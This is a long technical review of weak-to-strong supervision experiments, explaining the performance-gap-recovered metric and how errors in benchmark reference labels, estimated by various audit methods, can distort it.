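# Evaluating weak-to-strong supervision when the reference labels are themselves imperfect

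## What weak-to-strong experiments measure and where their labels come from

Weak-to-strong supervision means training a capable AI model on labels supplied by a less capable model or person. Researchers study it because of a limit in how developers train chatbots today. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a model's answers, and training pushes the model toward the answers they judged better. This works only while people can tell which answers are better. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a future model that writes a million lines of complicated code. Its human judges would be less capable than the model and could not tell whether the code was safe to run.

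Burns and colleagues, a team at OpenAI, proposed an experiment that researchers can run without waiting for a superhuman model. A small model stands in for the human supervisor, and a larger model stands in for the superhuman one. The experimenters have an answer key, so they can measure how much of its ability the larger model retains despite the poor supervision. But the key contains errors, and every score is based on a comparison with it.

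The true label of an item is its correct answer, which may be unknown to everyone running the experiment. The reference label is the answer the experimenters score against. Papers usually call it "gold" or "ground truth", but it may be wrong.

### Three models and one ratio

For their language tasks, Burns and colleagues took 22 public datasets, on subjects such as ethics, commonsense reasoning and sentiment, and split the training data of each in half. They took a small language model already trained on a large body of text and finetuned it on the first half, using the reference labels. This model, the weak supervisor, then predicted the answers for the second half, and they kept its predictions, errors included. They finetuned a much larger model, the student, on those predictions. To see how well the large model does with good supervision, they also finetuned another copy of the original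 large model, the ceiling model, on reference labels. They tested all three models on the same held-out items.

Training rewards a student only for matching its supervisor's labels, so it is not obvious that the student should ever outperform the supervisor. Burns and colleagues' explanation is that the student, a larger model, already represents the task internally from its earlier training, and the weak labels only have to draw out that knowledge. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiment with openly available models, explained the result in terms of prior belief. In its account, the labels fit the supervisor's flawed rules of thumb better than they fit the truth, but the student's prior favours the truth. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) still calls the finding counterintuitive and adds another mechanism, worked out for linear regression,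 in which a student that sees a limited number of labelled items cannot reproduce its supervisor exactly.

Burns and colleagues summarised the three test scores in one ratio, the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{ceiling model} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

Suppose the weak supervisor scores 60%, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%. The student has closed 12 of the 20 points between the supervisor and the ceiling model, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.6. A student that matches its supervisor gets 0, and one that matches the ceiling model gets 1. If the ceiling model had scored 76% instead, the same student's PGR would be 12/16, or 0.75.

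The performance gap recovered (PGR) becomes unstable when the gap between the weak supervisor and the ceiling model is small. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) used the same design to train reward models, which predict which of two answers people will prefer. In one setting, a student that beat its supervisor by 2.21 points had a PGR of about 2,700%, which implies that the ceiling model was only about 0.08 points better than the supervisor.

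The 2023 results varied widely by task. Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family spanning seven orders of magnitude in training compute. On the language datasets, plain finetuning recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and often more than 50% for the largest students. On chess puzzles, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. On reward modelling, it was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%. The most striking improvement came from the auxiliary confidence loss, an extra training term that reinforces the student's confident predictions even where they contradict the weak labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR on the language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%.

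OpenAI released code and announced a $10 million grants programme to encourage other researchers to work on the problem. EleutherAI, using a supervisor of 0.5 billion parameters and a student of 8 billion, found a positive PGR on all 21 datasets where the models had not already reached near-perfect scores. Later work has reported much higher PGRs, at least on small models. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used nine AI agents, which reached a PGR of 0.97 on a dataset of chat preferences in five days. The best method that two of the human researchers had tuned by hand over seven days reached 0.23 on the same dataset.

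### Where the reference labels enter

The student in a weak-to-strong experiment is not supposed to see any reference labels. EleutherAI describes using weak predictions to train the student and decide when to stop training it, and reference labels to train the supervisor and score the test. Reference labels still affect the result in four places.

Researchers use the reference labels to train the weak supervisor, whose predictions can pass systematic label errors on to the student. They also use the labels to train the ceiling model, where errors can lower the model's real ability or teach it the same systematic mistakes. The labels also guide the choice among methods. Burns and colleagues acknowledged that they had compared results with the reference labels many times while developing their techniques, though they kept their largest model and about half of the language datasets out of that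 process. When they stopped training at the point of best test accuracy, which they called cheating, PGR on the language datasets was 15 percentage points higher than at the end of training. In the automated project, Wen and colleagues let their agents submit predictions for scoring without limit, and acknowledged that their test set was "essentially" a validation set, meaning data used to choose methods rather than to evaluate the final result.

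The last place is the test itself. Accuracy in these papers is agreement with the reference label, whatever the true label may be.

### How people and models make the labels

Chess puzzles have about the cleanest reference labels possible, because the best move is a matter of calculation, not taste. Burns and colleagues gave the model the moves leading up to a puzzle position from lichess.org and asked for the next move. The reference label is the first move of the puzzle's solution.

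The language datasets come with answer keys, which their creators wrote or collected. Burns and colleagues turned each multiple-choice question into several yes/no items, each pairing the question with one candidate answer, and kept equal numbers of right and wrong candidates. One mistake in the key can therefore produce two wrong labels, one on the item with the option wrongly marked correct and the other on the item with the truly correct option, if that item was kept.

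Preference labels are human judgements. Burns and colleagues used OpenAI's private comparison data, in which each label records the answer a human labeller preferred. The public datasets used in the automated project are better documented. For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had at least three annotators rate each answer's helpfulness on a five-point scale. They added two more when the first three differed by more than two points, and kept the three ratings closest to one another. They then dropped about 10% of the samples because the ratings were still too far apart. Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.465 in the initial collection to 0.706 after improvements to the process and 0.791 after the final filter, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Clearer guidelines probably account for some of that rise, but deleting ratings that disagree also raises agreement automatically,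 whether or not the remaining ratings are right.

For the successor dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked annotators to compare two answers directly on a scale from −3 to 3 with no zero. They averaged the three scores that agreed most closely and rounded to the nearest whole number. Rounding can turn a majority preference into a tie. If two annotators slightly prefer the second answer and one slightly prefers the first, the average is one third, which rounds to zero. The researchers excluded such ties when training reward models.

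Labels with the same name can have different origins, even within one paper. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) compared training a model on labels it generates itself with training on human or "golden" labels. For Alpaca, a set of paired chatbot answers, the reference label for each test item was the majority vote of four people, but each human label in the training set came from one person. A model trained on those human labels therefore learned from noisier judgements than the ones it was tested against.

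Their GSM8K-verification task is to judge whether a language model's solution to a school mathematics problem is correct. The reference label depends on both the final answer and the intermediate steps. The researchers had another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, check the steps against the worked solution in the dataset, so part of the "golden" label comes from a language model. This is not unusual. Le and colleagues counted the preference dataset UltraFeedback among their gold-labelled sources, and its annotator was GPT-4, as Wang and colleagues pointed out in the HelpSteer3 paper.

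### Wrong, ambiguous and contested

A reference label can be imperfect in three ways, which call for different treatment. First, it can be plainly wrong, as when the answer key gives 50 for a sum that comes to 60. In this case a true label exists, and a careful check can find it.

An item can also be ambiguous. The answer to "What is the largest US state?" is Alaska by area and California by population. Someone has to rewrite the question, accept both answers or drop the item, because more expertise will not settle which answer was intended.

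Informed people can understand a question and still disagree on the answer. Four of Burns and colleagues' datasets come from ETHICS, a collection of moral judgements in which one task is to decide whether an excuse is valid. Many such items will be easy, but a contested one may have no true label to recover unless the experimenter fixes a target, such as the majority view of a stated group of people. Wang and colleagues noted in the HelpSteer2 paper that annotators' ratings can differ through real subjectivity as well as through misunderstanding. Their filter removed samples by the size of the disagreement, so it could not separate these two causes.

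### Counting errors on ten items

Where a true label exists, evaluation involves four quantities. A model's true accuracy, *a*, is the share of items on which it matches the true label. Its measured accuracy, *m*, is the share on which it matches the reference label. The reference error rate, *e*, is the share of items whose reference label is wrong. The shared error rate, *j*, is the share on which the model and the reference label are both wrong.

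The table below shows an invented test of ten yes/no items, with wrong labels in bold.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | *a* | *m* | *j* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True label | Y | N | Y | Y | N | N | Y | N | Y | N | | | |
| Reference label | Y | N | Y | Y | N | N | Y | N | **N** | **Y** | | | |
| Weak supervisor | **N** | **Y** | **N** | Y | N | N | Y | N | **N** | N | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
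| Student | **N** | N | Y | Y | N | N | Y | N | Y | N | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Ceiling model | Y | N | Y | Y | N | N | Y | N | **N** | **Y** | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

The reference is wrong on items 9 and 10, so *e* is 0.2. The student answers both correctly and loses a point for each. In this example, the ceiling model has learned the reference's mistakes from its training labels. It answers both items incorrectly and gains a point for each, because two wrong answers to a yes/no item always match.

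Measured against the reference labels, PGR is (0.7 − 0.6)/(1.0 − 0.6), or 0.25. Against the true labels, it is (0.9 − 0.6)/(0.8 − 0.6), or 1.5. The student appears to have recovered a quarter of the gap when it is actually better than its ceiling model. Label errors can also inflate PGR. If the last two rows are swapped, so that the student shares the reference labels' errors and the ceiling model does not, measured PGR is 4 and true PGR is about 0.67.

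A PGR above 1 is super-recovery, meaning that the student scores higher than the ceiling model. It is true super-recovery if this happens when both are scored on the true labels, and measured super-recovery if it happens when both are scored on the reference labels. Published experiments have reported measured super-recovery, which the swapped table shows does not imply true super-recovery.

### The ceiling is another trained model

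The arithmetic allows a student to score above the ceiling model, although the word "ceiling" suggests that such a score must be a mistake. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes the ceiling model's error as "the upper limit", and Burns and colleagues wrote that the ceiling should intuitively correspond to everything the strong model knows. But the ceiling model is the product of one training procedure on a finite set of labels, and a different procedure gives a different ceiling. When Burns and colleagues added a stage of training on the raw text of the reward-modelling data, both the students and the models trained on reference labels improved, so they had to compute PGR against a new, higher ceiling.

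The ceiling model sometimes performs worse than the weak supervisor. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats PGR as invalid in that case, and leaves it blank for one pair of models on two of four benchmarks. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes an extreme case in theory, an idealised high-dimensional problem in which a large model that starts from random weights learns almost nothing, even from true labels, and ends up worse than the weak supervisor.

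Some students may also outperform a well-trained ceiling model, because the weak supervisor may have learned things the larger model has not. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) tested this on 15 datasets and 12 pairs of models. Before any task training, the large models averaged 75.1%. Training on weak labels added 7.4 points and training on reference labels added 11.2, but the estimated gain from also using everything the weak supervisor had learned was 14.1. The weak supervisors scored 4.1 points above the starting level, so the students' average result gives a PGR of about 0.46 against the usual ceiling and 0.33 against the higher one.

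The most direct evidence in that study comes from test items that the ceiling model got wrong and the weak supervisor got right. The students answered 42.2% of these items correctly. "Right" and "wrong" here mean agreeing or disagreeing with the reference labels. If the reference label on one of these yes/no items is wrong, the ceiling model's answer was true, and a student marked correct had copied its supervisor's mistake.

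## How often benchmark labels are wrong

The more wrong reference labels a benchmark has, the more they can distort a weak-to-strong score. Published figures range from under 1% to almost 60%, but many are not label error rates for a whole benchmark. Some cover only items that an auditor already suspected, and others count any defect in a task, including unclear instructions.

### Error rates and lists of suspects

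In the simplest audit, a more reliable judge answers a random sample of items from scratch, and the auditors count how many reference labels were wrong. Every item has the same chance of selection, so the share of wrong labels in the sample estimates the reference error rate, *e*, for the whole benchmark. If 10 labels out of 200 are wrong, the estimate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 9%. The judge's own mistakes add to the uncertainty.

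In the 2024 MMLU-Redux project, Gema and colleagues re-annotated MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. They found errors in 6.49% of items, according to *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026).

Random checking is inefficient when errors are rare. At an error rate of 5%, about 19 of every 20 checks confirm a correct label. Most auditors therefore use models to flag suspicious items and send only those to a judge. The share of flagged items that turn out to be wrong measures how well the method picks them, but it is a poor estimate of the error rate across the whole benchmark. Dividing the confirmed errors by the total number of items gives a minimum for *e*, because the unflagged items may contain more errors. Estimating the full rate also requires checking a random sample of the unflagged items.

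### Confident disagreement with a trained model

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched ten popular test sets for label errors with a method called confident learning. It uses a model's predicted probabilities for items whose labels the model did not see in training. The method sets a threshold for each class, equal to the average probability the model gives that class on items labelled as belonging to it. If an image is labelled "cat" but the model's probability for "dog" is above the dog threshold, the method counts the image as a suspected dog mislabelled as a cat. Counting such cases for every pair of classes gives an estimated error rate for the whole dataset, and the accuracy of that estimate depends on the accuracy of the model's probabilities.

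Northcutt and colleagues had people check the labels that a model had flagged as suspect, and estimated an average error rate of at least 3.3% across the ten test sets. This is a lower bound because a wrong label isn't flagged if the model makes the same mistake.

Comparing a model's predictions with the labels reveals few errors if the model has already learned those labels. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers on a set of photographs, 40.2% of which human annotators had mislabeled. After 40 passes through the data, the classifiers reproduced at least 99% of the wrong labels, so comparing predictions with labels exposed at most 1% of the errors. The researchers' own method instead uses information about which network parameters each example would change in further training. It found 61% to 72% of the wrong labels,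 and about 97% of the labels it flagged were wrong.

Li and colleagues studied training sets, but the problem also affects benchmarks. If a model has memorised a wrong answer key, its answers will match the key's errors and so can't reveal them. The same applies to a ceiling model that has learned the reference's systematic mistakes from its training labels.

### Panels of models with human judges

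Several models together can flag suspect labels without any training on the dataset. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) used this method on a task where a system chooses the dictionary sense of a word in a sentence. They started from 4,917 items that another team had already corrected in 2022. Eight variants of the language model GPT-5.5 answered each item, and they flagged the 363 items on which at least six variants disagreed with the label.

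Three professional lexicographers then reviewed the flagged items independently, without being told which sense was the existing label. The researchers accepted a sense as the label only if at least two reviewers chose it. They changed 211 labels, confirmed 96, and removed the other 56 items because either at least two reviewers could not answer or all three chose different senses.

The lexicographers judged 267 of the suspect items faulty, or about 74%. Philippov and colleagues give no error rate for the whole benchmark, but if the lexicographers were right, it is at least 5.4%. The number of suspects depended on the voting rule. Lowering the threshold by one step would have added 59 items, and flagging every item with any dissent would have brought the total to 867.

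Having a panel answer every item from scratch gives an estimate of the overall error rate. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, audited all 1,047 test items of MedCalc-Bench, which asks models to compute medical scores from patient notes. Five copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro worked out each answer without seeing the original label, and the researchers generally required four of them to agree. This settled 887 items. The new answer differed from the original by more than 5% on 220 of these, and the panel classified another 66 as unanswerable from the notes. These 286 items make up 27.3% of the test set.

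Ye and colleagues consider this an underestimate, because the 160 unsettled items were probably the hardest. Three physicians also recomputed 50 of the most disputed items, with one physician per item. Their answers agreed with the new label on 37 items and with the original on 10. The new labels were clearly better, but they still failed on about a quarter of these items. A vote among five copies of one model will not reveal an error if all five misread a scoring rule in the same way, which can happen.

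### Item response theory

Item response theory comes from educational testing. It estimates the ability of each test-taker and the properties of each question together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. When the test-takers are AI models, the version with four parameters per item gives the probability that a model matches the reference label as

$$P(\text{match}) = c + (u - c)\,\sigma\big(s(\theta - b)\big)$$

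Here *θ* is the model's ability and *b* is the item's difficulty. The slope *s* sets how sharply the chance of a match rises with ability. The function *σ* is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. The lower limit *c* allows for guessing. The upper limit *u* is the chance that an extremely able model matches the reference.

Stronger models match the reference label more often when an item is labelled correctly, but tend to match it less often when the label is wrong, because they are more likely to give the true answer. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used this reversal to look for errors in seven benchmarks, with 20,986 items and 114 models. They fitted the curve to each item with *u* fixed at 1 and again with *u* fixed at 0, and flagged the item if the second fit was better.

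They dropped ties and items on which all the generative models agreed, then flagged 874 of the remaining 19,164 items, about 5%. To test the flags, they had GPT-5.4 read the models' arguments on both sides and classify the labels. It judged 81% of the flagged items to be mislabelled or subjective, against 3% of the unflagged ones. Among the 200 most suspicious items, excluding subjective ones, 95% were mislabelled.

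Because the judge also covered unflagged items, these figures allow a rough estimate of the error rate for the whole collection. About 700 of the flagged items were faulty, and 3% of the much larger unflagged group adds about 550. The overall rate is therefore 6% or 7%, and roughly four in ten faulty items were not flagged. This estimate depends on a model's verdicts, and when Land and Bikel read the top items themselves, they found that the judge sometimes endorsed a reference label when "subjective" would have been more accurate.

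The full method is only slightly better than ranking items by how often the ten strongest models disagreed with the reference label. That simpler ranking gave a list of the same length in which 78.6% of the items were faulty. The full method also needs a large panel of models. With seven models instead of 114, the share of true errors among the top 100 suspects fell from 98% to 71%.

Both approaches can wrongly flag a hard question as mislabelled. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions with plausible wrong options, and Land and Bikel assumed that its expert-written answers were correct. The method still flagged six of the benchmark's 165 items. Weak models answered these six almost at random, while strong models chose the same wrong option. Reviewers cannot tell such items from mislabelled ones by answer patterns, so Land and Bikel treat flagged items as candidates for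 review.

The share of flagged items varied with how the benchmark's creators produced the labels. The percentages below, calculated from Land and Bikel's counts, are rates of suspected error, not confirmed error.

| Benchmark | Main sources of the reference labels | Items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K and MATH (multiple-choice versions) | Final answers from the original datasets | 0.4% |
| GPQA Diamond | Expert authors, with two expert validators | 3.6% |
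| RewardBench | Human preferences, program tests and manual checks | 4.0% |
| RM-Bench | Errors inserted into good answers, program tests and answer matching | 6.5% |
| JudgeBench | Answer keys and tests from other benchmarks | 8.7% |
| RewardBench 2 | Checking programs, model judges and altered prompts | 10.1% |

Researchers use RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 to test reward models, including those trained with weak supervision. A single figure for either benchmark hides large differences between subsets. On RM-Bench, the method flagged 1% to 3% of items in the mathematics subsets but 32% in the hard chat subset.

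### Agents that audit whole tasks

Many newer benchmarks ask a model to repair software or analyse a data file, and a program grades the result. There may be no single label to recheck, because the score depends on the instructions, the files, the reference solution and the grading program. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a task whose instructions asked for chemical structures in a standard notation, while the grading program checked for drug names.

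Tu and colleagues gave all these parts to language models and asked them to find inconsistencies. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, the models found 12 defects that the benchmark's creators later confirmed. Experts had already revised 17 of 50 tasks from the bioinformatics benchmark BIXBench, and five models together found 83.3% of the separate issues behind those revisions. The output is a list of possible defects for experts to check, so its length should not be read as an error rate.

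Wang, Bianchi and colleagues used a similar method on a much larger scale. Their agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, inspected 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It reported major issues in 25.7% of the tasks and only minor ones in another 15.1%. The share with major issues ranged from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in safety and alignment.

This is the rate of reported defects across all the audited tasks, and a wrong answer key is only one kind of defect. In mathematics, for example, 65% of the major issues came from the instructions. The researchers checked 56 of the agent's major findings by hand and judged 73% fully correct and 91% at least partly correct. Under strict matching, the agent found 14 of 21 issues that the maintainers of the programming benchmark Terminal-Bench 2 had fixed.

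Expert review before publication does not remove every defect. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 software repair problems, selected in 2024 after three experts had reviewed each candidate. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) describes an audit of 138 of these problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that required one particular implementation and rejected other working solutions.

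The 59.4% error rate applies to problems chosen because a strong model struggled with them. About 82 of these problems were flawed, which is at least 16% of the full set. The 362 problems outside this group may also have flaws, including tests that accept bad solutions, which a search among failed problems is unlikely to find.

### Preference data used in weak-to-strong research

HH-RLHF is a public dataset from Anthropic in which people chose the better of two chatbot answers. Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, audited its test split of 8,552 comparisons. They showed a language model a similar, labelled comparison before each one and measured how this changed the probability the model gave to the recorded choice. They flagged the 450 comparisons with the most extreme results and had Gemini 3.1 Pro judge each alongside the similar comparison that contradicted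 it most.

When the researchers checked a random group of labels, Gemini rejected 18.4% of them, compared with 31.5% of the flagged ones. The random group gives a much better idea of how often Gemini would reject a label in this dataset than the count of confirmed errors does. Gemini confirmed 191 errors, some of them in the neighbours, and dividing that by the size of the test split gives 2.2%, which could easily be mistaken for the error rate.

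It is less clear whether those labels are wrong. Song and colleagues repeated the review of the flagged pairs with two other models, and all three models agreed on only 48% of them. At least two models confirmed 118 of the errors, and all three confirmed 38. No person rechecked the labels. On a question of preference, whether a label counts as wrong may depend on how strict the judge is.

The same team examined the training portion of HelpSteer2, one of the datasets in the automated weak-to-strong project. They looked for pairs of similar answers that shared a flaw, even though one had the top helpfulness rating and the other a low rating. Gemini found such a contradiction in 18 of 70 flagged pairs and 4 of 70 control pairs. This shows that the labels contain inconsistencies and that the method can select pairs where they are more common, but the selection was too narrow to estimate how common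 they are across HelpSteer2.

Neither Land and Bikel nor Song and colleagues examined the question-answering datasets SciQ and BoolQ or the ETHICS datasets. Their figures do not apply to these datasets, whose labels come from different sources.

### Random slips and systematic errors

Two benchmarks with the same error rate can have different kinds of error. Random errors are unrelated from one item to the next, while systematic errors recur wherever the same conditions arise.

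MedCalc-Bench appears to contain both isolated and systematic label errors. To produce its labels, GPT-4 extracted facts from patient notes, and hand-written programs then computed the scores. In one case, Ye and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 confused haemoglobin with albumin and recorded a physically impossible value, which may have been an isolated error. The program for the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness, counted one feature twice, which can inflate the label on any item that uses the program.

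Mechanical labelling rules were the most common source of error in Land and Bikel's review. For some RM-Bench items, the creators took a good answer, inserted factual errors into a copy and labelled the original as better. They also varied the style of the answers, so a very short original can be paired with a detailed copy. The copy may then be more useful despite its errors, but the rule still labels it as worse.

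Errors also pass from one dataset to another. Land and Bikel found later benchmarks that contained wrong answers copied from GSM8K and from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Sometimes a single mistake reappeared in many generated variants. A random sample of such items gives less information than its size suggests, because several of the errors may be copies of the same mistake.

Some flagged items have no single best answer, for example because two options are duplicates or the answer depends on a convention. The lexicographers in the word-sense study often disagreed on the flagged items because the dictionary separates some meanings so finely. When Philippov and colleagues merged closely related senses, GPT-5.5's score rose from 95.6% to 98.7%, so most of its remaining "errors" involved these fine distinctions.

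Training on better labels can also improve a model. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of a small model, one on the original MedCalc-Bench labels and one on the recomputed labels. Late in training, the copy trained on the original labels agreed with the physicians on 38.4% of the 50 disputed items, compared with 51.9% for the copy trained on the recomputed labels. The experiment does not separate random from systematic errors, since either can harm training, but it suggests that a ceiling model trained on a faulty reference may perform well below what the same model could achieve with better labels.

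### Do corrections change the ranking of models?

Correcting a benchmark's labels often changes every model's score without changing the models' ranking. Northcutt and colleagues removed or corrected the errors in their test sets and found that the rankings stayed the same. They warned of reordering only for test sets where errors are much more common, though later papers often cite their study as evidence that label errors reorder models.

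Song and colleagues' results show the same stability on a smaller scale. They trained a model on each of four versions of the HH-RLHF training set, the original and three cleaned in different ways, and scored the resulting models before and after correcting the 191 errors in the test set. Every score rose by 0.7 to 0.9 points, and the ranking did not change. The best cleaned version's lead over the original grew from 0.51 to 0.59 points.

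The word-sense study is a clear exception. Philippov and colleagues scored the same predictions from 11 systems against three successive sets of labels for the same 4,861 items. Of the six systems in the table, SANDWiCH and ESCHER are specialised word-sense systems, and the others are general language models.

| System | Original labels | 2022 correction | 2026 correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4% | 91.8% | 95.6% |
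| Claude Fable 5 | 85.6% | 91.9% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2% | 92.1% | 94.9% |
| SANDWiCH | 86.6% | 86.1% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.2% | 81.0% | 82.7% |
| ESCHER | 77.7% | 80.8% | 81.4% |

SANDWiCH ranked first on the original labels and sixth on the 2026 labels. Its score fell because it had matched more of the labels that were later changed than of their replacements. GPT-5.5 gained 10.2 points from label changes alone, so at least 10.2% of the original labels differ from the 2026 ones.

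The 2026 correction may favour language models, since the lexicographers saw only items on which GPT-5.5 disputed the label. This cannot explain the change at the top, because SANDWiCH had already dropped to sixth under the 2022 correction, which did not use GPT-5.5. The order of the three leading models differs under each set of labels, and Philippov and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between any two of these models on the final set.

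Correcting a wrong label can take a point from one model and give one to another, changing the gap between them by at most two points. If a fraction *e* of a test's labels are wrong, correcting them all can therefore change the gap in accuracy by at most 2*e*. If 3.3% of the labels are wrong, for example, a lead of more than 6.6 percentage points cannot reverse. A smaller lead may reverse, but only if the errors favour the leading model.

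Some errors favour particular models. Land and Bikel found that one reward model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with 78% of the references they flagged on preference tasks, while its peers agreed with 38%. They suggest it may have trained on overlapping data or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark, though they could not test either explanation. Its leaderboard rank is more likely than its competitors' to depend on the errors.

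Wang, Bianchi and colleagues report that removing tasks flagged as flawed changed model rankings and raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. Removing any group of tasks that most models fail will raise the average, so the increase alone does not show that the removed tasks were flawed.

Weak-to-strong research needs more than a stable ranking, because the performance gap recovered (PGR) depends on the distances between the scores of the weak supervisor, the student and the ceiling model. PGR would stay the same if a correction raised all three scores equally, but in the word-sense study the score changes ranged from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 10.2.

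## Random errors in the reference labels

PGR can stay the same even when label errors change the three scores by different amounts. Random errors lower an accurate model's score more than a poor model's, because a model loses a point to a wrong label only if it answered correctly. But they shrink the gap between any two models by the same factor, so PGR, which is a ratio of two gaps, doesn't change. This holds only if the reference's errors are unrelated to the models' errors, and even then the ratio becomes harder to measure.

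### Why the errors cancel

On a two-class item the model is right or wrong, and so is the reference label. That gives four cases, with these shares of the test:

| | Reference right | Reference wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | *a* − *e* + *j* (match) | *e* − *j* (no match) |
| Model wrong | 1 − *a* − *j* (no match) | *j* (match) |

The reference is wrong on a share *e* of the items, and the model is wrong on *j* of them too, so the reference alone is wrong on *e* − *j*. Subtracting that from *a*, the share on which the model is right, leaves the share on which both are right. As in the ten-item example, the model also gains a point when both are wrong. Adding the two matching cases gives

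$$m = a - e + 2j$$

For the ceiling model in that example, this is 0.8 − 0.2 + 0.4, or 1.0.

Errors are independent if the reference is wrong equally often on the items the model gets wrong and on those it gets right. The shared error rate is then the product of the two separate error rates, *j* = (1 − *a*)*e*, and the identity becomes

$$m = e + (1 - 2e)\,a$$

The difference between two models' measured accuracies is therefore (1 − 2*e*) times the difference between their true accuracies. PGR divides one such difference by another, so the factor cancels. If *e* is 0.10 and the weak supervisor, student and ceiling model have true accuracies of 0.70, 0.85 and 0.90, their expected measured accuracies are 0.66, 0.78 and 0.82. PGR is 0.15/0.20 = 0.75 on the true labels and 0.12/0.16 = 0.75 on the reference labels.

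This works without knowing *e*. Recovering the true accuracies is harder because solving the equation for *a* requires an estimate of *e*. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar linear relation for language models that judge other models' answers, and estimates the judge's error rates from a small set of human labels. In its simulations with 100 human labels, every practical method performed worse than a test that used the judge's exact error rates.

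The cancellation applies to scoring, but random errors in the training labels can still make the ceiling model worse. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2020) describes a middle range of dataset sizes in which a network learns the task but also fits every wrong label, so its true accuracy is about 1 − *e*. With far more data, the network can no longer fit the errors and approaches perfect accuracy. A test set with random label errors still gives the correct PGR relative to the ceiling model the researchers trained, even if that model is poor.

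### The price in test items

Two models score differently on a yes/no item only if they give different answers, and then exactly one of them matches the reference. A wrong label gives the point to the other model, but it does not change the number of items on which the models differ. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the standard error from these item-by-item differences. For yes/no items, the formula reduces to

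$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{d - \Delta^2}{n}}$$

where *d* is the share of items on which the two models' answers differ, Δ is the difference between their scores and *n* is the number of items. Random reference errors leave *d* alone and shrink Δ, so the noise is about the same while the gap is smaller. The test set has to grow by roughly 1/(1 − 2*e*)² to compensate. That is 1.2 times as many items at an error rate of 5%, 1.6 times at 10% and 2.8 times at 20%. The same factor appears in the theory of training on noisy labels. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) corrects for two-class errors by multiplying by 1/(1 − 2*e*) when both classes have the same error rate, and squaring that multiplier gives the increase in variance.

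Random label errors increase the number of test items needed by a larger factor when measuring one model's accuracy than when comparing two models. *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels* (Lam and Stork, 2003) calculates how many noisy test items are worth one perfectly labelled item, assuming a known error rate and independent errors, and finds that the number can be surprisingly low. At an error rate of 10%, it is about 1.7 for the weak supervisor in the example above and 2.6 for the ceiling model.

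The number of noisy items needed to replace one clean item rises as models become more accurate than their labels. Cormack and Kołcz report in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth* that labels from users or third-party adjudicators contain more errors than the best spam filters make. Suppose a filter is right on 98% of messages and 5% of the labels are wrong at random. Then about 72% of the filter's measured errors are label errors, and replacing one clean item takes four noisy ones.

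### When a ratio exceeds 1 by chance

A PGR above 1 only requires the student to outscore the ceiling model on one particular test set. In the running example, the student is truly 5 points worse than the ceiling model. If the two models differ on 15% of items and the test has 200 items, the student will outscore the ceiling model about 3% of the time with true labels and about 6% of the time when 10% of the labels are wrong at random.

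Some published leads of students over ceiling models are small enough that chance could plausibly explain them. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025), one student scored 21.2% on mathematics problems, against 19.6% for the ceiling model and 11.4% for the weak supervisor, for a PGR of about 1.2. All the scores are multiples of 0.2%, which is consistent with a 500-problem test, on which the student would lead the ceiling model by eight problems. If exactly one of the two models matched the reference on 15% of the problems, the standard error of the lead would be about 1.7 points, slightly more than the 1.6-point lead.

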